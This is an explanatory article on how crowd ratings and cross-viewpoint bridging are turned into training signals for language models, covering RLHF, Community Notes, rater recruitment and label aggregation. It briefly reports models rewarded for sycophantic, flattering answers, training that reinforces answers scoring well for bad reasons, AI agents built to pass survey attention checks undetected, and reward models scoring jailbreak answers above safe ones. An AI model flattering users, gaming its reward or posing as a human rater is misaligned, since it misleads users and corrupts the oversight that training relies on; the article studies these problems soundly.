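# Crowd ratings and cross-viewpoint agreement as training signals for AI models

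## How people's ratings become a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word across a vast body of text. A model that predicts well may still answer badly, for example by continuing a question with more questions or repeating an error because it is popular. Developers therefore add later stages of training, including one that uses people's judgments of the model's answers to adjust the model. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses human labels to build a second model that scores answers, then trains the first model to produce answers that score highly.

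Labels have mostly come from small teams of paid workers. Two other sources have drawn interest: large numbers of raters from the general public, and raters who usually disagree with one another, whose ratings count most when they agree. Social media platforms already use agreement between such opposing raters to decide which corrections appear under posts, so much of the evidence about this method comes from the platforms rather than from AI laboratories.

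### From one comparison to a changed model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows the whole path of a label, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out each step. They began with GPT-3, a model that had only learned to predict text, and had contractors write sample answers for it to imitate. The labels came next. A contractor received a prompt, often one that a customer had typed, together with between four and nine answers from the model, and ranked them. Ranking four answers settles six pairs; ranking nine settles 36. Each pair is a preference label: a record that one or more people judged one answer better than another. (A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is a preference label too.)

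The team used contractors' rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The reward model can then score new answers without the contractors. The language model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A contractor's choice between two answers therefore affects many answers that no contractor will see. Because this process also reinforces answers that score well for bad reasons, the team added a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version of the language model.

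Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the choices into scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives it in the form that reward models use. Each answer has a score s, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

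P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Say the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula returns 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 raters should choose A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

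Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the example, if a rater picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and training slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If a rater picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and training narrows the gap by nearly three times as much. These changes cancel out when 73 of every 100 labels favour A.

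The other 27 may come from careless clicking, a different reading of the prompt or a settled minority view, but the gap in scores is 1 in every case. The finished model doesn't preserve the split either. Reinforcement learning pushes it towards the higher score, so unless the penalty on drift is strong, it will give answers like A nearly always rather than 73 times in 100. According to the textbook's companion slides, *Lecture 8*, real preferences also shift with framing and can run in circles (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of single scores can reproduce.

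### Approval and truth

A truthfulness label records that people judged a statement accurate or misleading, and developers use it as if it were the correct answer. A preference label shows only which answer people chose, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, just better than the alternative because it is, for example, clearer or less wrong. Two answers that both misdate a battle can still produce a usable preference label.

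When collecting training labels for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the team really cared about. Truthfulness still improved. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where answers should use only information from the supplied text, the fabrication rate fell from 41% to 21%.

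So approval did carry some information about truth, but it reflected other things too. When asked why one should eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT listed theories, and when asked about a cannonball fired at a pumpkin, it hedged for a paragraph. The team suspected that the hedging came from its instructions to labellers to reward humility. Lambert describes sycophancy, a more awkward bias that labelling instructions seldom anticipate, in which raters favour answers that flatter or agree with them, even when those answers are less truthful.

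To conclude that a statement is true because people approved of it, a developer therefore has to show that the raters could tell whether it was true, and that accuracy affected their ratings more than tone or loyalty did. Having many raters is not enough, since a thousand who share a misconception outvote the ten who do not. A good result from the same raters is not enough either, because, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, warned, it shows only that training has fitted the raters' judgments, not that those judgments capture what anyone wanted.

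### Whose judgments

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model followed the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers themselves. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and chose them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Pairs of contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, the team had only one person label most comparisons, so the data doesn't show where contractors would have disagreed on those.

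Some evidence suggests that it did not matter much which 40 people did the labelling. The team split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of the left-out group 70% of the time. This shows that one set of screened contractors can stand in for another, but everyone in the test had passed through the same hiring process, so it does not show that they can represent the public.

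Projects that do collect several labels per pair usually resolve disagreements by taking the majority. In the dataset behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common label from three workers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This measure treats the researchers' opinion as correct and any departure from it as noise. That is sensible for summaries of online posts, though even researchers differ. On the four-way comparisons in the 2019 paper, its authors agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. It is not sensible for a question about abortion or immigration, because the dissenting labels may be the most accurate report of what some people think. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target, and that an answer that mainly affects a minority might call for giving that minority's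 labels more weight.

The business has grown since then. Lambert reports that professional workforces still produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that a contract of around $500,000 is considered small. AI systems now supply some of the labels, but the leading developers do not disclose what share.

One alternative is to collect ratings from a broad crowd. Chat products already show some users two answers and record which one they pick, and many let anyone mark an answer good or bad. This increases the number of raters from dozens to potentially millions, but developers still have to decide how to combine the ratings. If they simply count votes, the largest group's preference wins whenever groups disagree.

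Bridging scores an item by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree, rather than by its total approval. Of 100 raters, for example, 70 might belong to one political camp and 30 to the other. Answer X pleases all 70 and none of the 30. Answer Y pleases 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30, which is 60% of each camp. X wins a vote count by 70 to 60, but Y scores higher under bridging. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose training language models on this kind of signal instead of preferences from a "small group of labelers". They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

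### Community Notes

The largest working example of bridging is Community Notes, the system in which users of X, formerly Twitter, add context to posts that may mislead. A contributor writes a short note with a source, and other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses only the raters' past ratings to work out who tends to disagree with whom, then estimates how much of a note's approval those differences do not explain. If that remainder is high enough, the note appears under the post for everyone. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues say in *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built the system, that X's staff have no button to promote or demote a single note. Outsiders can download the code and the data to check the result. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* cites a study that found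 that 8.3% of notes on X appear, after an average wait of 26 hours.

The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot with 500 participants and no bridging. A note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", and readers had to visit a separate site to see it. The team introduced the bridging algorithm during the pilot, then opened the system to the whole United States in October 2022 and to the world that December. In June 2024 YouTube announced a US trial (Reuters, *YouTube tests context 'notes' feature for videos*, 2024), with a bridging algorithm and hired evaluators as the first raters. Meta followed in 2025 on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, adopting X's algorithm and ending its fact-checking programme in the United States. By September 2026 Meta claimed more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, but Mündges considers these figures poor evidence of success (*Meta Brings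 Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, 2026). The United States was still the only country with a full launch, according to Meta's *Community Notes* page, though tests had begun in 16 Latin American countries. TikTok wrote its own bridging algorithm for its Footnotes feature and kept its professional fact-checkers (Engadget, *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes*). US viewers began to see footnotes in July 2025.

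Raters judge whether a note is helpful, so a displayed note may not be a reliable label for whether the post above it is true. The builders do give a reason to treat it as one. In their experience, people who have disagreed substantially in the past tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. This claim about raters' behavior can be tested. Still, the team itself avoids the phrase "fact check", and that caution seems warranted. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed the notes on Meta's platforms around the 2026 US midterm elections and found that some served a purpose other than fact-checking.

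A missing note is even weaker evidence. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked at posts on X that made false claims about the same elections and found no note on 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. A developer who labeled posts without notes as accurate would have trained a model to treat those false claims as true.

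Anyone training a model on ratings like these has to determine whether the labels measure what the developer wants, which could be truth, usefulness or acceptability to people who disagree. They also have to decide how to combine thousands of ratings into one score, and whose ratings should count more. Because the score affects what millions of people read or how a model answers them, some will try to manipulate it, so developers also need to know how people can distort the labels, and by how much.

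## Recruiting raters and choosing the answers they compare

Developers who want ratings from more than a few dozen contractors can hire members of an online panel, fill quotas that match a census, ask for volunteers, or collect reactions from people who already use a product. The choice affects how much ratings cost, why people give them, and who is never asked.

### Where raters come from

An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to do surveys and small tasks for money. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, hired 1,500 members of one such panel, Prolific, to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers. They paid £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average, so wages came to roughly £16,000 for 68,371 rated answers, or about 23 pence each.

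However, a panel can supply only people who have joined it. Outside Britain and the United States, Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the team ran 33 country-specific studies to stop the most active workforces from filling the sample. The group included people born in 75 countries, but it was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. Paid workers also have a reason to rush through the task.

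Quotas correct some of the imbalance. A recruiter sets a target for each group and stops accepting young men, for example, once their target is met. PRISM includes two samples recruited this way to match the British and American censuses on age, gender and ethnicity, but Kirk and colleagues still found some skew when they checked the samples against recent census data.

Raters who match the population on some traits can be unrepresentative on others. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, hired 3,603 raters in five countries for Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta. They picked a subset in each country that roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. In the American subset of 350 people, 34% called themselves left-leaning and under 15% right-leaning, a slightly wider gap than before the balancing. A bridging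 method applied to this subset would be short of right-leaning raters. Education was the hardest trait to balance, and only 8% of the American raters had no education beyond secondary school.

Careful recruiting also costs more. Raters for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and the team needed a second round of hiring to reach groups the first had missed. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by video call.

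*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 unpaid volunteers wrote and rated the messages in an open dataset for training chatbots. Points and leaderboards kept people working, and many of the points depended on how other volunteers judged a contribution. The project gathered 461,292 quality ratings, but the volunteers were an unusual group. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. A small number of enthusiasts did a large share of the work. Spanish became the second most common language, after English, because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had publicised the project.

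People who already use a chatbot are cheaper still, and they judge answers to questions they wanted to ask. They click because an answer pleased or annoyed them, or because the product offered them a choice. Their ratings leave out people who don't use the product and users who ignore the buttons. Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM's ranking of models with one from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between models' answers. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some small open models did significantly better. Differences between the two groups of raters may explain part of this, as may differences in their questions. Arena visitors ask more about coding and other practical tasks, while PRISM's raters had instructions to raise values and controversies.

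### How many people should rate each answer

If a group makes up a share p of the population, and n randomly chosen people rate an item, the probability that none of them belongs to the group is:

(1 − p)^n

If five raters are drawn at random for each item, a group that makes up 10% of the population will have no member rating 59% of items (0.9^5). With ten raters per item, the group is still absent from 35%. It takes 29 raters to reach a 95% chance of including at least one member.

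One member's opinion is not enough to show what the group thinks. A sample of 29 people includes about three from the group on average. If the group splits 70 to 30 on a question, at least two of three randomly chosen members will hold the view that most of the group rejects about one time in five.

Stratified sampling is a cheaper solution. The developer divides the population into groups and draws a fixed number of raters from each. If the minority is 10% of the population, a sample of three minority raters and seven others has about as many minority members as 29 random raters would on average. The developer must then correct for the minority's larger share of the sample. For example, if 80% of the minority and 40% of everyone else prefer answer A, then A has 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44% support in the population and loses. But in the uncorrected sample it has 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%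 support and wins.

To test how much the choice of raters matters, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from their American and British samples, took each group's favourite model, and looked up how the wider population had rated it. Smaller groups more often chose a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 American men tended to choose worse for the country than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the average person than representative groups did, but worse for people who were not white, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the harm. No model could have pleased everyone, since Americans who saw the most popular model beside three others chosen at random rated it top only 45% of the time.

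These calculations assume that several people rate the same item. Most preference datasets, including PRISM, have one rater per prompt, which hides disagreement just as it did for InstructGPT. A fixed budget of 10,000 ratings can cover 10,000 items once or 1,000 items ten times. Wider coverage may be more useful for ordinary preference training, but bridging requires overlap, because an algorithm can only learn who disagrees with whom from items that both people have rated.

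### Answers that are too alike

Even a perfectly representative crowd can express preferences only among the answers it is shown. For example, some people struggling with a loss would want a chatbot's reply to draw on their faith, while others would want a secular reply. If all four candidate replies are secular, a rater who wanted a religious one still picks one of them, and the label records only which secular reply they preferred.

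To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues took two dimensions that political scientists use to describe differences in values around the world. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression, which stresses autonomy and tolerance. The team wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and prepared three answers to each, one for each end of a dimension and one for the middle. A fourth answer was the default response from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. About 30% of the prompts used other dimensions instead, such as traditional against progressive gender roles. The polling company YouGov then showed 20 of the prompts to each of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil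 and India.

Respondents varied widely within every country and much less between countries, so a developer who recruited from five countries and treated nationality as a stand-in for values would have missed most of the disagreement.

The models' answers varied far less than people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 leading models of the time and used another model, GPT-4o, to place the answers on the two dimensions. In English, nearly all the models were at the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Only 41% of people's preferences fell in the region the models covered.

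That figure leaves out every occasion on which a respondent chose the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, when picking at random would give 25%. The team excluded these choices because the default usually sat at the same end as one of the prepared answers, which gave that end two of the four places. The result is therefore better evidence about the range of answers than about their popularity, and it doesn't show that 59% of people dislike what the models write.

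Developers usually produce candidates by asking a model the same question several times and relying on randomness in its word choice to vary the answers. Raising or lowering this randomness did not reliably widen the range of values in the answers. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. When someone who was procrastinating asked GPT-4o for a chat, all four of its replies opened with "Of course!" and went on to ask what was on the person's mind.

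The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which means generating the answers together so that one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Instructing the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" is enough to do this. GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinator then differed in substance, with one recommending starting with just five minutes of the task and another defending slowing down. Across models, traditional answers now appeared in 60% of sets and survival answers in 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither.

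To test whether this helps training, Zhang and colleagues took the prompts from PRISM and attached three sets of candidates: ordinary answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately different answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o labelled the candidates, playing a rater who always prefers one of the four values. The team trained two sizes of Llama on these labels with four methods, then had GPT-4o judge how often the trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's. The table gives the results for the smaller Llama under direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference labels without a separate reward model. A win rate of 50% means the trained model did no better than the original.

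| Value the labels favoured | Ordinary answers, one model | Ordinary answers, 21 models | Deliberately different answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Deliberately different answers beat both alternatives in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. When the team changed the model's weights rather than just showing it examples, win rates ranged from 55% to 96%, wider than the "70-90%" in the paper's text. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results. That is fair for comparing the three sets of candidates, because the same judge handled them all, but it doesn't show that people would notice or welcome the improvement. Zhang and colleagues call this positive result weaker than their negative one because they tested only values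 on the two dimensions.

They then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 human comparisons, 66% of them in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi and the rest in English. In each conversation, a rater first chose among three deliberately different answers and one default, then chose among four deliberately different answers on each of up to three more turns. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, and raters explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt.

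The team had Llama generate those shared prompts on fairly uncontroversial subjects, such as travel, writing and career advice, and instructed it to avoid politics, health and misinformation. The prompts suit research on taste and everyday values but are much less useful for studying how a mixed crowd judges disputed facts.

OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers, whereas InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers from the model OpenAI was training. Reinforcement learning improved OpenAssistant's models less consistently than it had improved InstructGPT, and Kilcher and colleagues suspected that the human-written replies were part of the reason.

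### How the question changes the label

The same raters can label the same answers differently depending on what a developer asks them. For example, raters might compare three answers to the question of whether vitamin C will cure a cold. One is a warm yes, another is a curt no, and the third is a no with advice on easing the symptoms. If the developer asks which answer they prefer, many may choose the warm yes. Asking which is most helpful directs their attention to the advice. If the developer asks which answers are accurate, a careful rater has to accept both noes and reject the yes, and may need to look something up first.

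Past projects gave their raters nearly opposite instructions. Zhang and colleagues told theirs to rely only on personal opinion and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. OpenAssistant told its volunteers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and not to rank replies by personal belief. They had to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct one and above a false one. They could also skip a reply if they couldn't tell whether it was valid. That rule is sensible for any question about accuracy, because a forced guess looks the same in the data as knowledge. The project merged several volunteers' rankings by a voting method, which makes sense only if they were all trying to answer the same question.

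OpenAssistant's labels are therefore closer to judgments of truth than Community Alignment's, which are closer to expressions of personal preference. The projects also used different raters and answers, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in labels comes from wording.

PRISM did not give its raters a definition of a good answer. They moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Slider scores show how strongly a person feels, and a developer can convert them into rankings later. But one person's 70 may be another's 90. Longer answers and answers that ended with a question scored higher, and refusals scored lower, though such features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

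Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked raters how important various qualities were. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, but raters' stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. The team thought the design of the task might explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a developer who wants labels for truth should ask about truth directly, and not assume that people who value accuracy will consider it when they say which answer they like.

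### Automated respondents

Ratings generated by AI are of little use as human feedback. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. In 6,000 trials, it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the questions survey companies use to catch people who are not reading. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

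Westwood showed what such an agent can do with a survey, and acknowledged that nobody knows how many are at work. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves out the difficult part, because to earn money on a managed panel an agent would also need a credible account history and would have to avoid the patterns in device data and behaviour that platforms look for. Westwood did not test whether an agent could do this. They also distinguish these agents from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, which is already common. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample admitted to doing so on open-ended questions. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

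Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later preprint, funded by Prolific, that examined about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. Fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably hadn't written, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's own detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector and that Prolific has a financial interest in the result. The 125 surveys also came from only five AI systems, so they are weak evidence about an agent built to escape detection. The study used participants with high approval ratings, so a project that accepts anyone might receive a larger share of AI-written responses.

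The flagged responses were mostly poor, and the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts. Chatbots they ran on the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. A check for careless work will therefore stop a script or a bored human but let a chatbot through. Community Alignment used this kind of check. In its attention tests, only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt, and the team removed raters who chose wrongly twice. These tests and other quality checks led the team to remove more than 350 people. OpenAssistant deleted messages containing phrases such as "as a large language model", which catches only people who paste without reading. Zhang and colleagues also had auditors check raters' written reasons for signs of AI, but Westwood's agent could match its prose to the education level of its invented persona.

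Checking raters' accounts looks more promising than checking their answers. Verified identity, device records and a long work history all make it harder to run many fake raters, whether software or people supply the answers. Much of this work is done by people. Litman, who investigated the trade in survey answers, describes people buying and selling Mechanical Turk identities on Facebook in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, published by the Association for Psychological Science. Litman concludes that apparent bots are often people in other countries who know little English. None of these account checks will catch a genuine panel member who asks a chatbot which answer to choose.

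False ratings do more damage when they agree with each other. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 16% of the ratings come from machines. If the machines choose at random, A's share falls to 58%. If they all choose B, it falls to just over 50%. Raters who consult the same chatbot are closer to the second case, since they submit copies of one judgment. If those raters had disagreed on earlier items they rated themselves, a bridging algorithm would count the copied ratings as agreement between opposing camps.

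## Combining ratings by vote counts and rater reliability

Suppose 100 people approve or reject each of three answers to the same prompt. Eighty belong to group A and 20 to group B, and the two groups often disagree. The table shows how many people approve of each answer.

| | Group A (80 raters) | Group B (20 raters) | All 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 76 (95%) | 4 (20%) | 80% |
| Answer 2 | 52 (65%) | 14 (70%) | 66% |
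| Answer 3 | 24 (30%) | 18 (90%) | 42% |

A vote count uses only the last column, so answer 1 wins, although four out of five people in group B reject it. Answer 2 has a majority in both groups and comes second.

Vote counts also give careful and careless raters equal weight. A developer who could tell them apart would have good reason to give the careful ones more.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

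Developers usually ask raters because they have no answer key, so they can't mark each rater's work directly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem in medicine, where people make mistakes when filling in patient records and nobody knows the true entries. Their method estimates the raters' error rates and the true labels together.

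The full version learns a table for each rater, giving the probability of every label the rater might choose for each possible true label. It can distinguish a rater who calls nearly everything misleading from one who calls almost nothing misleading. The simplest version learns one number per rater, the probability p that the rater labels an item correctly. Gao and Zhou (2013) analyse this version in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*.

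The method usually begins with a majority vote on every item and treats the results as provisional labels. It estimates each rater's accuracy from how often the rater matches those labels, then recalculates the labels with more weight on the accurate raters. It repeats these two steps until the numbers settle. For questions with two equally common labels, Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, give the best weight for a rater whose accuracy is known:

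weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, the same as the combined weight of two raters who are each right 75% of the time. A rater who is right half the time does no better than guessing and gets a weight of 0.

For example, five raters might label four statements as accurate (1) or misleading (0):

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
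| Votes of each of three raters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Votes of each of two raters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three raters match the majority label on all four items, and the two match it only on items 1 and 4. The three therefore have an accuracy of 100%, which would give them infinite weight. A common fix is smoothing, which here means adding one right and one wrong answer to each rater's count. The three then have an accuracy of (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 5/6 and a weight of 1.61. The two have an accuracy of (2 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/2 and a weight of 0.

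Raters voted three to two that the statement in item 2 is accurate. After reweighting, each of the three votes multiplies the odds by five and the other two no longer count, so the odds that the statement is accurate are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1, a probability of about 99%. Further rounds barely change this. The method has turned a narrow majority into near certainty using only the votes themselves. If one of the three had voted like the other two, the method would have given items 2 and 3 the opposite labels with equal confidence.

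### When disagreement is a sign of error

This confidence is justified if each item has a correct label and raters make their mistakes independently. Accurate raters then agree with one another more often than careless ones do, so agreement is evidence of accuracy. For example, a photograph either shows the event a post claims or it doesn't, and a rater who keeps getting such questions wrong should count for less.

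The gain can be large when most raters are guessing. Suppose 100 of 10,000 raters are always right and the rest toss coins. A majority vote is wrong whenever the coin tosses favor the wrong answer by more than 100 votes. Gao and Zhou's analysis implies that this would happen on about 16% of items, and that the vote's accuracy would approach that of a coin toss if the experts were much rarer. Given enough items, the Dawid-Skene method can pick out the experts and make almost no mistakes.

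Estimating rater reliability helps less when the majority shares a misconception. Li and Yu show that, as a crowd grows, a majority vote approaches perfect accuracy if raters are right more than half the time on average, and approaches complete error if they are right less than half the time. Dawid-Skene has the same problem, because reversing every label and replacing each rater's accuracy p with 1 − p explains the votes equally well. The votes alone are therefore not enough to determine which version is true. Gao and Zhou choose between them by assuming that the average rater does better than chance. If that assumption is false, they choose the wrong version, in which the most accurate raters appear to be the least accurate.

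Raters who know one subject well can lose their influence when most items concern another. In an example that Gao and Zhou credit to Nihar Shah, half the raters are right 80% of the time on one type of item and guess on another, while the other half have the reverse expertise. Suppose there are 100 raters and 10,000 items, of which 9,900 concern national politics and 100 concern one region. The method estimates each rater's accuracy almost entirely from the national items, so it gives the national experts a weight of about 1.37 and the regional experts about 0.01. The national experts' guesses then decide the labels on the regional items, which are close to random. A plain majority vote would get more than 99% of those items right, because the guesses would mostly cancel out.

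### When disagreement is not error

Questions of taste or value have no correct label, but the method assumes they do and so treats dissent as error. In the three-answer table, the majority accepts answers 1 and 2 and rejects answer 3. If these verdicts are taken as correct, group A's raters are right 77% of the time on average and group B's 33%. If the same pattern held over many prompts, a typical rater in group A would get a weight of 1.19 and one in group B would get −0.69.

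A negative weight makes sense for a rater who reliably gets facts wrong, because reversing that rater's votes recovers useful information. Here it reverses group B's preferences, so the group's 18 approvals count as evidence against answer 3 and its 16 rejections count as evidence for answer 1. A developer could prevent this by setting negative weights to zero, but group B would then have no say.

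An answer about immigration may contain a statistic and a judgment about what is fair. A single overall rating doesn't show whether group B is mistaken about the statistic or disagrees with the judgment. A developer who wants to use reliability weights therefore has to ask raters about the two separately and apply the weights only to the factual question.

### The voting rule inside RLHF

Ordinary RLHF usually pools preference labels without judging the raters or keeping track of who gave each label. This is still a voting rule, even if the developer never chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns choices into scores, ranks answers by their Borda count.

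In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns one point from each voter for every rival ranked lower. For preference labels, the equivalent is:

Borda count of A = the average, over all other answers B, of P(A preferred to B)

The proof assumes unlimited labels, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Actual training meets none of these conditions exactly, so RLHF only approximates a Borda count.

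For the three-answer table, suppose that raters choose an answer they approve of over one they reject, and choose at random when they approve of both or reject both. Answer 1 then beats answer 2 in 57% of comparisons, which is 50% plus half of the 14-point gap in approval. It beats answer 3 in 69%, so its Borda count is 63%. Answer 2 scores 52.5% and answer 3 scores 34.5%. The reward model ranks the answers in the same order as the vote count, and group B's objection to answer 1 again does not affect the result.

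The two rules can also disagree. Suppose 60 raters rank answer X first, Y second and Z third, while 40 rank Y first, Z second and X third. X beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But all 100 raters prefer Y to Z, so Y's Borda count is (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%, compared with 60% for X, and the reward model scores Y highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head.

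It is debatable whether that is a failure here, since nobody ranks Y last and 40 people rank X last. The effect of Z is harder to defend. Without Z, X wins by 60 to 40, so including an answer that nobody ranks first changes the winner. Developers generate the candidate answers, so their choice of what to include can affect the outcome as much as the raters do. The comparison with elections has limits, though. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports an objection from Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write countless related answers and changes as developers collect more labels.

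### Small majorities and strong preferences

Borda counts also ignore how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. If reading about the grant lowers satisfaction by one unit for each of the 80% who do not need it and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20%, the average user gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But 80% of the labels still favour leaving the grant out.

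More labels wouldn't help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed method can always rank answers by their average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. They also show that the reward model does get the order right if people's judgments vary around the average in the same random way for every answer. Occasional careless clicks can meet this condition, but a low-income minority's need for one particular answer does not, because it isn't random. The team acknowledges that asking people how strongly they feel is also risky, since a system that follows intensity can end up serving whoever holds the most extreme views.

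One proposal is a modest change to the reward model so that it learns a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range is wide where raters conflict and narrow where they agree. In a test on a dataset from Anthropic, half of the labels rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones. The model had no information about which labels were which, but it still detected the conflict. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when a model learned from the helpfulness labels alone and 77% with the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with both together.

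The conflict affected how the reward models scored answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of these prompts. For a model that learned a range of scores, the rate was 32% when the team used the average of each range and 13% when they used a point near the bottom, which penalises answers whose labels conflict. With the lower point, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The team did not test how a chatbot trained with these reward models would behave.

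Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people's preferences. They suggest that developers should estimate each person's preferences separately, then choose openly how to combine them.

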